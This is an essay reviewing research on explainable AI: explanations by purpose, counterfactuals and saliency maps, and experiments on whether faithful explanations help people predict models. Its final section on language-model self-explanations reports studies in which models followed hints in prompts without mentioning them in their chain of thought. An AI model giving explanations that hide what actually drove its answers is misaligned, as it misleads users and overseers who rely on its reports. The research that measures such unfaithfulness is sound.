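An explanation by purpose can be faithful if the machine has something that works as a purpose. Suppose a self-driving car contains a planner, a program that stores a destination, works out several ways to drive the next few seconds and gives each a penalty for delay, discomfort and risk of collision. The car stops at the crossing because driving on would have carried a high collision penalty. "It stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrians" is an accurate account of that computation, and an engineer can check it by setting the collision penalty to zero and running the scene again. If the car drives on, the explanation was right. If it still stops, something else was enough to stop it, perhaps a rule about crossings.

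Suppose another company trains a model only to copy the steering and braking in recordings of human drivers. This car stops at the crossing too. The drivers in the recordings braked to avoid hitting people, but the model may have learned only to brake at white stripes with upright shapes beside them. The explanation that the car stopped to avoid the pedestrians would then describe the drivers' purpose, which the listener has projected onto the model.

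Watching one car stop at one crossing won't reveal which kind of system it has. But Gyevnar and colleagues mention that a purpose persists when circumstances change, which suggests a test. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. Similarly, if the road is too icy to stop in time, a car that acts to avoid the pedestrians should steer round them, while a car that has only learned to brake at crossings will brake and slide. A copying model might pass many such tests if its training had given it something that functions as a goal. The explanation by purpose would then be faithful at least to the model's behaviour, whatever its internal workings.

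*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies how people respond to explanations from BDI agents, which are built out of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. For such an agent, "because it wanted X and believed Y" can be a literal report of what is in the program. At the other extreme, a credit scoring model only adds up points. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a refused applicant may be entitled to an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals, as well as the inputs that counted against her. The bank does want its money back, and presumably chose its model and its limit of 50 points for that reason. But it had the same purpose when it approved her neighbour, so the purpose explains why the bank scores applicants, but not why this applicant failed.

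Explaining a machine's behavior by its purposes can also shift blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a manufacturer could describe what the car wanted or intended, as if it were a driver, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it.

An experiment with robots shows how easily people can come to prefer explanations that project a purpose onto a machine. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves because all three ran on the same program. It had learned by trial and error to estimate the reward each possible move would bring, and it always made the move with the highest estimate. The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud". One displayed the estimates as bare numbers,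 another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third gave reasons in ordinary language. A separate translation model produced those reasons, and it was designed to write what a person might say after making the same moves.

Participants ranked the robot that gave numbers last, although the numbers were what the robot really acted on. The odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the one that announced its moves as for the one that gave numbers. The comparison was hardly fair, since the researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which move each belonged to. Because the program had learned to reach the food safely, a remark about keeping clear of a boulder could be true of its behaviour, but participants had no way to check.

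### Why counterfactuals did better with a breathalyser app

In earlier experiments, people had favoured counterfactual explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues discuss one by Celar and Byrne (2023), about an app that checks whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants learned that a person was over the limit because of how much they had drunk. Others learned that the person would have been under the limit if they had drunk less. Participants found the counterfactual version more helpful.

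After seeing 16 decisions with explanations, participants predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, and they were equally accurate whichever kind of explanation they had read. This doesn't quite support Gyevnar and colleagues, who cite the work as evidence that counterfactuals also make people better at predicting a system. In a follow-up experiment, people had to decide whether they themselves would drive, and counterfactuals did make their decisions match the app's more often. When the researchers reversed all the app's decisions, so that it was always wrong, people no longer preferred counterfactuals.

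Gyevnar and colleagues think the complexity of the system helps explain why people liked counterfactuals about alcohol but not about driving. The alcohol app applies a simple rule with a threshold, so the reader can learn from a counterfactual which side of the threshold a different case would fall on. Few people would attribute intentions to such a rule. But a car in traffic looks like an agent, and "if there had been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped" leaves out the purpose of stopping. A counterfactual can include the purpose if it changes the action instead of the cause, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", but the researchers had deliberately asked for counterfactuals that change the cause.

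This is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways too. The sentences about alcohol came in matched pairs with the same content, one with "because" and one with "if". The sentences about driving were free answers to different requests, one of which didn't ask for an explanation. Separating these influences would require testing matched sentences about both a simple system and a complex one, which neither team did. For now, the safest conclusion is that no mode is best everywhere, and that a developer shouldn't assume a preference found with one kind of machine holds for another.

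### What readers add to an explanation

Preferences reveal little about what people go on to believe about the machine. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) tried to predict those beliefs for heat maps, which they call saliency maps. In their theory, people who see no explanation expect an AI to answer as they would. When people see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and lean towards expecting the answer whose map matches better.

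In symbols, for a map e and a possible label c:

P(c | e) = P(c) × m(c) / [sum of P × m over all the labels on offer]

m(c) = exp( −λ × (1 − similarity) )

P(c) is how likely the reader thought the label before seeing the map. The similarity is between the map and the one people would draw for that label, and λ sets how quickly a poor match counts against a label. Suppose a reader looks at a photograph and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI called it a toaster and a 20% chance that it called it a quill. The map has a similarity of 0.2 to what people would circle for "toaster" and 0.7 to what they would circle for "quill". If λ is 4, the reader should now put the chance of "quill" at about 65%. (The labels come from one of the paper's own cases, but the numbers are invented.)

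To test this, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 30 that an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had mislabelled. One group guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Another group did the same with a map, and further groups drew the regions they thought important. Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the classifier to see what they saw. Maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate where the classifier had been wrong and slightly less accurate where it had been right.

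The theory's predictions of how accurate people would be on each image had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy. This slightly overstates the theory's success. The researchers hadn't planned the calculation in advance, and the predictions start from what people guessed without a map, which could account for much of the agreement. The predictions got worse when the researchers removed the comparison of maps or replaced it with a cruder one that added up differences pixel by pixel, and this is better evidence for the theory.

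If the theory is right, a faithful map can mislead. In the earlier example, a model labels a picture "bee" because of the flower in it, so an accurate map covers the flower. A reader would circle the flower only to explain the answer "flower", and so will guess wrongly when asked whether the model answered "bee" or "flower". Such mistakes are more likely the more surprising the model's evidence is. In the experiment, maps made people's guesses less accurate for 33 of the 89 images. Yang and colleagues attributed such cases to poor explanations, but they didn't check whether those maps misdescribed the classifier or described it correctly but were misread. Scoring the maps for faithfulness would separate the two cases, which readers' guesses alone can't do.

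*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail what readers add to an explanation. It draws on research into how people explain each other's behaviour, and distinguishes an actor's view of the world, the things that shaped this view, and outside causes that affected the result without affecting the view. In its example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the car read a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drove at 50, met a bump it couldn't see and left the road. The car's view was that the limit was 50. The sign and the dirt shaped that view, and the bump was an outside cause. A reader understands each of these by contrasting it with an alternative, such as a clean camera or a flat road.

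Explanations of AI models usually supply only some of these pieces, and readers tend to fill in the others from what they would have thought in the machine's place. Suppose a model labels a cat a carnivore, and a method that looks for human concepts inside the model reports that it detected whiskers. The reader will naturally assume that it detected them on the cat's face. But the model may have mistaken long grass in the background for whiskers, in which case it will also label other animals in long grass carnivores. The reader would then misunderstand the model even though the report was accurate. Attribution scores leave the opposite gap, because they show which part of the input mattered but not what the model detected there.

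Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation by what it leads the reader to believe about the model. It succeeds if further observations don't contradict those beliefs. They consider faithfulness useful for this but not necessary, and point out that people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of accuracy. They recommend giving readers all the pieces of an explanation and letting them try further cases until they find no more contradictions.

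This is a good account of what an explanation is for, but explanations still need to be accurate. A reader's understanding of how the model behaves is accurate if no possible observation would contradict it. If the reader has checked it against only a few observations, it may be wrong, and the paper doesn't say how long a reader should keep checking. The applicant who believes the bank refused her because of how long she had been in her job will see nothing to contradict that until she applies again a year later. The analysis also relies on how an imagined reader might interpret each method, so it shows which misreadings are possible but not how common they are.

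### Do people differ?

Gyevnar and colleagues say that people differ in which causes they value, but their results don't show this. Their statistical models allow for some raters being more generous than others, but not for some preferring purposes while others prefer mechanisms. The researchers did check whether the effect of the modes varied from scene to scene, and it hardly did. They cite *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), among other work, to support their claim about people. That paper reports hints from interviews and comments that technical training affects how people see explanations, and proposes studying the question.

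Ehsan and colleagues later studied this by showing their three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and to 83 people of similar age and education who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they differed on the other two. People without AI training had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher. The students also thought the numbers showed more intelligence than plain announcements. They preferred reasons to announcements on all five qualities they ranked, whereas the untrained group clearly did so only for friendliness.

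The students liked the numbers even though nobody had labelled them, and the researchers concluded that both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, reports that people without AI training took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent. The two groups did differ, but their preferences don't show which explanation either group should have been given. The groups also differed in ways other than training, since the untrained people were paid workers from an online platform and not students.

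The explanation people prefer may depend as much on what they expected the machine to do as on who they are. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) summarises an experiment by Riveiro and Thill, in which people saw a system classify texts. When the output was what they had expected, an explanation of why the system gave it seemed appropriate. When the output surprised them, neither that explanation nor a counterfactual one seemed appropriate. This is a problem for developers, because people are most likely to want an explanation when something has surprised them. Perhaps a surprised user wants to know where their own understanding of the system went wrong, and neither kind of explanation addresses that.

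Averages can hide differences in what people prefer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* compared full explanations with shorter ones that gave only the contrast with an alternative action. Across 161 responses, people's ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly in any of the six scenarios. But when the researchers asked people directly which kind they preferred, the answers in one scenario formed two separate clusters, with few people near the average between them.

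By contrast, the study by Nimmo and colleagues found very few effects of age, gender, experience with AI or five personality traits on how people used, trusted and understood the system that flagged comments. Older participants and those more open to new ideas did somewhat worse on the test of understanding, but all the traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and question whether tailoring explanations to personality is worth the effort.

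The conflict with the study of robots is smaller than it looks. Hardly any of Nimmo and colleagues' participants knew much about AI, so the researchers couldn't have found a gap like the one between students and untrained people. Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, a list of important words. The results suggest that personality has little to do with how well people understand such a list, but leave open whether some of them would have done better with a different kind of explanation.

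### From variation to the limits of faithfulness

According to the argument from variation, a faithfulness score can't fully measure how good an explanation is for a particular person. The score is the same for every reader, but people differ in which causes, goals and alternatives they want to hear about, and in how they interpret the same explanation.

If people differ only in what they like, the argument is weak. Someone who defends faithfulness can reply that some people also prefer flattering medical advice, and nobody objects to judging advice by its accuracy for that reason. Most of the evidence so far is about what people like. The students' preference for unlabelled numbers is a difference between groups, and the right response is to label the numbers.

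People can draw different conclusions from the same accurate explanation. Suppose the first bank tells two applicants in a letter that it refused them because of missed payments and high debt, and this is true of both. One thinks the bank refused him only because he had both problems, so he pays down his debt and gets the loan. The other thinks either problem would have been enough. She can't undo her missed payments, so she gives up, although paying down her debt would have got her the loan too. A test that only compares the letter with the model will give both letters the same mark.

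This version of the argument succeeds, but it doesn't really depend on variation among readers. If every applicant misread the letter as she did, the score still wouldn't reflect the misreading. The argument depends on what a person already believes, just as the argument from selection depends on the question a person is asking, and examining the model can't reveal either. Variation adds a practical difficulty, because correcting the letter for the average reader won't correct it for everyone. It is unclear how serious this difficulty is. The evidence suggests that technical training and prior expectations matter more than personality, so a bank might need one letter for applicants and another for its auditors, but probably not a different one for each applicant.

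The argument also doesn't favour replacing faithfulness with popularity, or adding popularity to it. No machine had the drivers' purposes that people liked so much in the animations, and people would have rated their satisfaction just as high if a real car had stopped for a different reason. The bank would learn more by describing an applicant with missed payments and no debt to people who had read its letter, and asking them whether she would get the loan, than by asking them how satisfied they were.

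## Whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model

Asking readers of the bank's letter about another applicant is a test of simulatability. Researchers have used such tests to check whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model, with mixed results. Explanations with higher faithfulness scores have often been no more useful to people, but in an experiment that set faithfulness to exact levels, people learned less from the less faithful explanations.

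### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some of their definitions refer to mental states that nobody can observe. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, suggest that researchers in explainable AI define understanding by what a person can do with a system. They sort these abilities into six groups. The table applies the six groups to the first bank's model, in which missed payments and high debt together raise an applicant's score from 10 to 70.

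| Ability | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing that "70" is a risk score |
| Assessing | Judging whether the refusal was unreasonable or unfair |
| Predicting | Saying what the bank would decide about someone else |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would get the applicant the loan, or altering the model to make it fairer |
| Explaining | Describing how the missed payments and the debt produced the score |
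| Designing | Specifying a model that meets the bank's requirements, part by part |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be harder, but a person can have a harder one without an easier one. For example, someone might be able to explain how the score came about but know too little about lending to judge whether it was reasonable. People also need different abilities. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment has to assess one decision, while an auditor also has to predict whether the bank's later decisions will be fair.

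Most experiments relevant to faithfulness test how well people can predict a model's output, which is easy to score. But Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes the outputs. For example, a broker who has sent a bank hundreds of applications may be able to predict which ones it will refuse without knowing why.

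### The feeling of understanding

People's own reports of whether they understand a model are unreliable, though they are easier to collect than test results. People feel that they understand how something works in much greater depth than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants overrated their knowledge of how zips and helicopters work.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had read feature attributions. According to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, participants in that study treated an explanation of one output as information about the whole model. The refused applicant would make this mistake if she concluded from her SHAP score of 40 for missed payments that missed payments always add 40 points, when they add 30 for someone without high debt.

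Xuan and colleagues ran their own study with 200 people that used only explanations certain to be faithful. They explained two models simple enough to show directly, a decision tree and a weighted sum of inputs, in four ways: the model's structure, a plot of where its decisions change, a counterfactual, or a list of how important each input was. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it did not show. A counterfactual, for example, does not show which input matters most.

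People understood the lists of importance and the plots best, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than people who noticed that the explanation left the matter open. So a reader can find a faithful explanation clear, feel sure they understand it, and still be wrong about the model.

People's confidence sometimes reflects whether they are right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a model that identifies birds, and participants were more confident when their answers were correct (an average of 2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they were wrong (2.32). But in an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as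 when they were right. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

### How to test whether people can predict a model

In a forward simulation task, a person sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what the model would do with an altered version of the input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the same name for a task in which people alter the input themselves to get a different output. That task is closer to what Speith and colleagues call intervening, because the person starts from the outcome and works back to an input.

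The right answer in these tasks is the model's output, even when it is wrong. A participant in *Keeping Parts Honest* could identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model would misidentify it. Researchers therefore need to include enough test cases that the model gets wrong, or participants who had learned nothing about the model could do well just by identifying the birds themselves.

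*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model uses the explanation to predict the explained model's behavior. Simulatability and faithfulness are better kept separate, because people can make wrong predictions from an accurate explanation.

An explanation can also leak the answer. Suppose the bank's letters give two reasons whenever it refuses a loan and one reason whenever it approves one. A participant who sees the letter with the decision blacked out could predict it every time by counting the reasons, without learning anything about missed payments or debt. A heat map could also leak the model's answer if its shape depended on that answer.

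Researchers can prevent this by hiding the explanations during the test. Participants study some explained examples and then predict the model's answers in new cases without explanations. Because no explanation can leak the answer, participants can do well only if they have learned something about the model that applies to the new cases.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this design to test six feature attribution methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five photographs with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and then repeated both steps twice more with further photographs. Participants could look back at the earlier examples during the tests, to limit the effect of poor memory.

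Six groups studied each photograph with a heat map, and each group's maps came from a different method. A baseline group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the photograph, made without using the model. If people learned more simply because a map made them look harder, the control group would learn more too.

There were three tasks, with different participants in each:

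- **Huskies and wolves.** The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The model told two plant families apart. Their leaves have similar shapes, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edges.
- **Foxes.** The model told kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers.

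In the animal tasks, the model was wrong about half of the photographs, so recognizing the animals gave participants no advantage.

Colin and colleagues measured how useful a method was by comparing people who had studied its maps with people who had studied none:

Utility-K = P(a person trained with explanations predicts the model's answer) / P(a person trained without explanations predicts the model's answer)

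K is the number of examples studied so far, and a ratio above 1 means the explanations helped. After the first five photographs of huskies and wolves, people who had seen GradCAM's maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's answers, compared with 55.7% for the baseline group, a ratio of 1.39. The overall Utility score combines all three rounds. In the table, an asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no explanation.

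| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Real explanations can help people understand a model, and the control group's results suggest that they helped not only by holding people's attention with a map. But no method was best in every case. Plain gradients came last, or tied for last, among the real methods for huskies and wolves but tied for first for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

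Colin and colleagues think the maps failed in the fox task because a heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. A map over the snow behind a husky is enough to show that the model used the snow, but a map over a fox's ears leaves the reader to work out whether the model used their size, shape or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the methods were less useful when those regions were more alike. This is a good explanation, but the three tasks also differed in other ways. The fox model's mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs, and even the baseline group was no better in the last round than in the first.

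### Useful methods and faithful methods

Colin and colleagues also checked whether more faithful methods were more useful, using a deletion score to measure each method's faithfulness. The relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores.

This evidence is too weak to establish that the most faithful explanations are less useful. There were only six methods in each task, and deletion scores are unreliable. The maps also differed in how complicated they looked. In the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful, so a faithful method might have done badly because its maps were hard to read. If the most faithful explanations do turn out to be less useful, developers who try to raise faithfulness scores are making their explanations worse for people.

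Other comparisons of existing methods have had similar results. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map in 2025 using people's opinions, tests of their understanding and automated scores, and the three evaluations did not agree. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, notes that people may rate one method higher but perform better with another.

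### Accurate, borrowed and random maps

A cleaner test would vary only how faithful the explanations are. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) came close to this. In its experiment, 1,058 participants guessed the ages of people in photographs. Some guessed alone, and others also saw a model's guess, with or without a saliency map.

There were three kinds of map. Accurate maps came from the model that made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Others came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so these maps often marked the background as well. Random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture. Participants always saw the first model's guesses, so the second model's maps and the random maps did not describe how the first model had reached them.

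| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Guess and borrowed map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Bad maps did not significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people stayed to the model's guess. People rated the accurate maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71 when asked how easy to understand and how reasonable the explanations were. The researchers showed another group no maps and introduced the model as a teammate called Pat. That group's average error was also 8.0 years.

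Developers should not assume that people will notice a bad explanation and become more careful. Some people did notice, and one wrote that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others said the ages sounded about right and accepted them.

But the experiment provides little evidence about understanding. Participants saw the model's guess, so they never had to predict it. Someone could have learned which wrinkles the model relied on without knowing whether 43 was a good guess. The study may also have missed a modest effect. Chu and colleagues had designed it to detect differences of a year, and the average error was 0.7 years lower with accurate maps than with random ones.

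*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarizes other experiments in which clearly wrong explanations did measurable harm. In one by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds less accurately when the AI's explanations were wrong, and non-experts were affected most. Spitzer and colleagues found that people who received wrong written explanations of architectural styles did worse both with the AI's help and afterwards without it. These studies measured task performance, so they don't show whether the explanations gave people false ideas about the model or just changed how much they relied on it.

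### What annotators thought of faithful maps

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) compared faithfulness with people's opinions on a much larger scale. They hired 24 annotators to judge explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifications, and collected 633,000 ratings in a dataset called PASTA. Annotators rated, among other things, whether an explanation matched the one they would give, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand.

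For the methods that produce heat maps, the researchers also calculated faithfulness by combining versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using four ways of altering the pixels. With black patches, faithfulness correlated at 0.11 with how well the explanation matched the annotator's own and at 0.08 with how easy it was to understand. With the other three, no correlation with these qualities exceeded 0.04. Even a correlation of 0.11 means faithfulness accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

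Of the 13 methods tested on one classifier, LIME had the highest average faithfulness but the lowest rating for matching people's own explanations, 2.51 out of 5. FullGrad had the highest rating, 3.50, and one of the lowest faithfulness scores.

The faithfulness scores barely distinguished the methods, so they are weak evidence of a conflict between what is faithful and what people like. LIME's average was 0.15 and FullGrad's was 0.11, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.2 around those averages. For two other classifiers, every method averaged 0.02. Scores that differed so little were unlikely to agree closely with anyone's opinion of the methods. The ratings are limited too, because nobody tested whether the annotators understood anything about the classifiers.

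Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people's ratings and faithfulness scores measure different aspects of an explanation, and that developers should use both. They trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to pick the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image. The chosen explanations were slightly more faithful than average, so following people's preferences did not require reducing faithfulness. But when the researchers used only the predicted rating to determine what a map should highlight, the maps marked spurious regions and left out others.

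### Counterfactuals that were all true

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested automated scores for counterfactual explanations. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals from models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, sorted people into obesity categories, or detected heart disease. A typical explanation showed a case next to an altered version that the model would have classified differently. Participants rated how accurate the model's classification seemed, and how understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying the explanation was. The researchers averaged these ratings into one quality score.

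They compared the ratings with seven automated scores. Some simply measured how many features the counterfactual changed and by how much. Others measured how close the altered case was to real cases in the training data, or whether a second model classified it the same way. Across all 85 explanations, only one score was significantly related to quality, with a correlation of 0.31. That score measured how much closer the altered case was to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six had correlations below 0.1.

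Results for the separate datasets were stronger but inconsistent. For mushrooms, several scores correlated negatively with the ratings, one as strongly as −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. Most formulas that combined the scores predicted people's ratings less accurately than guessing the average would have.

The study had only 25 or 30 explanations in each dataset, so it could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably reply that a score meant to stand in for people's judgement should correlate strongly with it.

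The direction of some of the relations is less certain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number was a better rating. The paper interprets the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes. That is right only if the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, which they do not mention doing. If they didn't, people preferred more and larger changes.

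Most of the seven scores do not measure faithfulness, so the study can't show that faithfulness is unimportant. Liedeker and colleagues used only counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so all 85 were accurate in that respect. People might have rated false ones much lower, or they might not have noticed that they were false. The study does show that researchers cannot yet rely on these scores to choose between true counterfactuals.

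### An experiment that set faithfulness directly

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided having to measure faithfulness by inventing both the AI and its explanations. Its 200 participants saw jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers drew every line at random, then added a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B. The peak or valley was hard to find by eye because its position was random and the rest of the line rose and fell about as much. A heat map showed participants where to look.

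The researchers knew exactly where the peak or valley was, so they could control how faithful the map was. For one group, the highlighted stretch covered the whole peak or valley. For the others, it was shifted to one side, so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley and some of the line next to it. The maps otherwise looked alike. Participants had 20 practice trials, with the AI's answer shown after each one, and then 20 test trials without answers. They could see the maps during the test, but the maps didn't reveal the answer because their position was unrelated to the class.

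| Overlap of map with peak or valley | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI significantly better with fully faithful maps than with maps that were 70% or 55% faithful. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The researchers think this points to a threshold between 70% and 100% faithfulness, below which explanations stop being useful.

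The data fit a steady decline just as well. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points between 100% and 85% and by about 8 between 85% and 70%. At 70%, people were doing little better than guessing, so accuracy had almost no room to fall further. If there is a threshold, developers can ignore small differences between methods that are already above it, but if the decline is steady, even small improvements in faithfulness are worth having.

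With perfectly faithful maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, but many others stayed near 50%. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule the AI used. Nine described a different pattern and two said they had found none. These 11 could predict the AI without being able to explain it, though perhaps they had noticed the peaks and valleys and couldn't put this into words.

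The study also shows why researchers should not just ask people whether they understand, especially when the explanations may be unfaithful. In the group with the least faithful maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole performed barely better than chance. People's ratings of their explanations correlated somewhat with their performance when the maps were fully faithful (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not when the maps were less faithful.

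This experiment is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, because the groups differed only in how faithful their maps were. But it used one artificial task with a very simple rule, and the simulated AI was always right. It also had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether the less faithful maps misled people or just didn't help.

### Why faithfulness scores predict so little

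At least three things could explain why faithfulness made a clear difference in this experiment but faithfulness scores predicted so little in the others.

The scores may be poor measures of faithfulness. A score that depends heavily on the colour that replaces a deleted pixel, or that hardly separates one method from another, will have little relation to what people learn, however much faithfulness itself matters. The experiment with jagged lines supports this explanation, because the researchers knew how faithful each map was rather than estimating it. But poor scores cannot explain why so many people learned nothing from perfectly faithful maps.

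Those failures make more sense if faithfulness matters but heat maps are hard to learn from. The people with perfect maps knew where to look but still had to work out that the AI was checking for a peak or a valley. When asked what the AI had used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas and did not mention the line. Readers in the fox task had the same difficulty. A more accurate map of a fox's ears still would not show what the model detects in them.

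Explanations may also help for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The main support for this comes from Chu and colleagues' results, in which people did about as well with a teammate called Pat as with an accurate map. The experiment with jagged lines showed that faithfulness makes some difference. Still, it is plausible that once explanations are reasonably faithful, how clear they are or which of the true causes they mention matters more than slight differences in accuracy.

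The scores are probably poor and heat maps are probably a poor format, since each problem explains results that the other doesn't. It is unclear how much other qualities explain the remaining results, because none of these experiments varied faithfulness and format together.

### A test that would tell them apart

Researchers could vary both with a model as simple as the first bank's. They would give its inputs made-up names so that participants could not rely on what they know about lending. Everyone would study the same decisions. One group would get true explanations, and another would get false ones that replaced an input that mattered with one that did not. Half of each group would see the inputs highlighted in colour, and the other half would read a sentence that also stated how those inputs changed the score. A third group would get no explanations. Afterwards, everyone would predict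 the model's decisions in new cases without help, and the researchers would calculate the usual faithfulness scores for all the explanations.

If people learned more from true explanations than from false ones, whether they read sentences or saw highlights, but the usual scores didn't distinguish the two, the problem would be the scores. If people learned more from true explanations only when they read sentences, the problem would be the highlights. If people learned equally well from true and false explanations in both formats, something other than faithfulness must be helping them.

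The researchers could add a group that reads true explanations mentioning only one of the two inputs that mattered. If this group made worse predictions than the group that read about both inputs, inaccuracy could not be the reason, because neither group would have read anything false.

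## When a language model explains itself

In the experiment with jagged lines, many people who studied perfectly accurate heat maps still couldn't work out what the AI was detecting. A sentence can state this directly. It can also say that an applicant's missed payments counted for more because her debt was also high, which a list of separate scores can't express. Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that it can also mention background knowledge that isn't in the input. Language models write such sentences about their own answers whenever someone asks, so self-explanations seem to solve the problem of format.

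Inaccuracy is harder to notice when a language model explains itself in words. The model learns to write from text that people wrote, so its explanations are readable whether or not they are true. Someone who sees a heat map scattered over a blank wall may suspect that something has gone wrong, but a false self-explanation has no such visible sign of error.

### Describing a decision and taking part in it

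A language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons written afterwards may describe the decision, but they can't have influenced it. When the model writes its reasons first, as a chain of thought, it computes its answer from text that includes them, so the answer may depend on them. Siegel and colleagues use the term explanatory faithfulness for whether an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness adds the requirement that the answer depends on the explanation.

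A text can influence an answer without accurately describing how the decision was made. A language model could write a harsh paragraph about the applicant's missed payments because of her postcode, then refuse her because of that paragraph. This resembles the selector that read her postcode but passed on only her missed payments. An explanation written after the refusal could accurately name the postcode as a reason, even though that explanation did not influence the decision.

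Researchers test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought by altering the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues tested whether the text leaves something out by putting hints in the prompt, such as a statement that an expert favoured a certain answer. Models often followed the hints without mentioning them. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models increasingly resist such hints. If a hint doesn't influence a model's answer, the explanation can leave it out and still be faithful, so the test reveals nothing about the model's other explanations.

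### Does the explanation mention what mattered?

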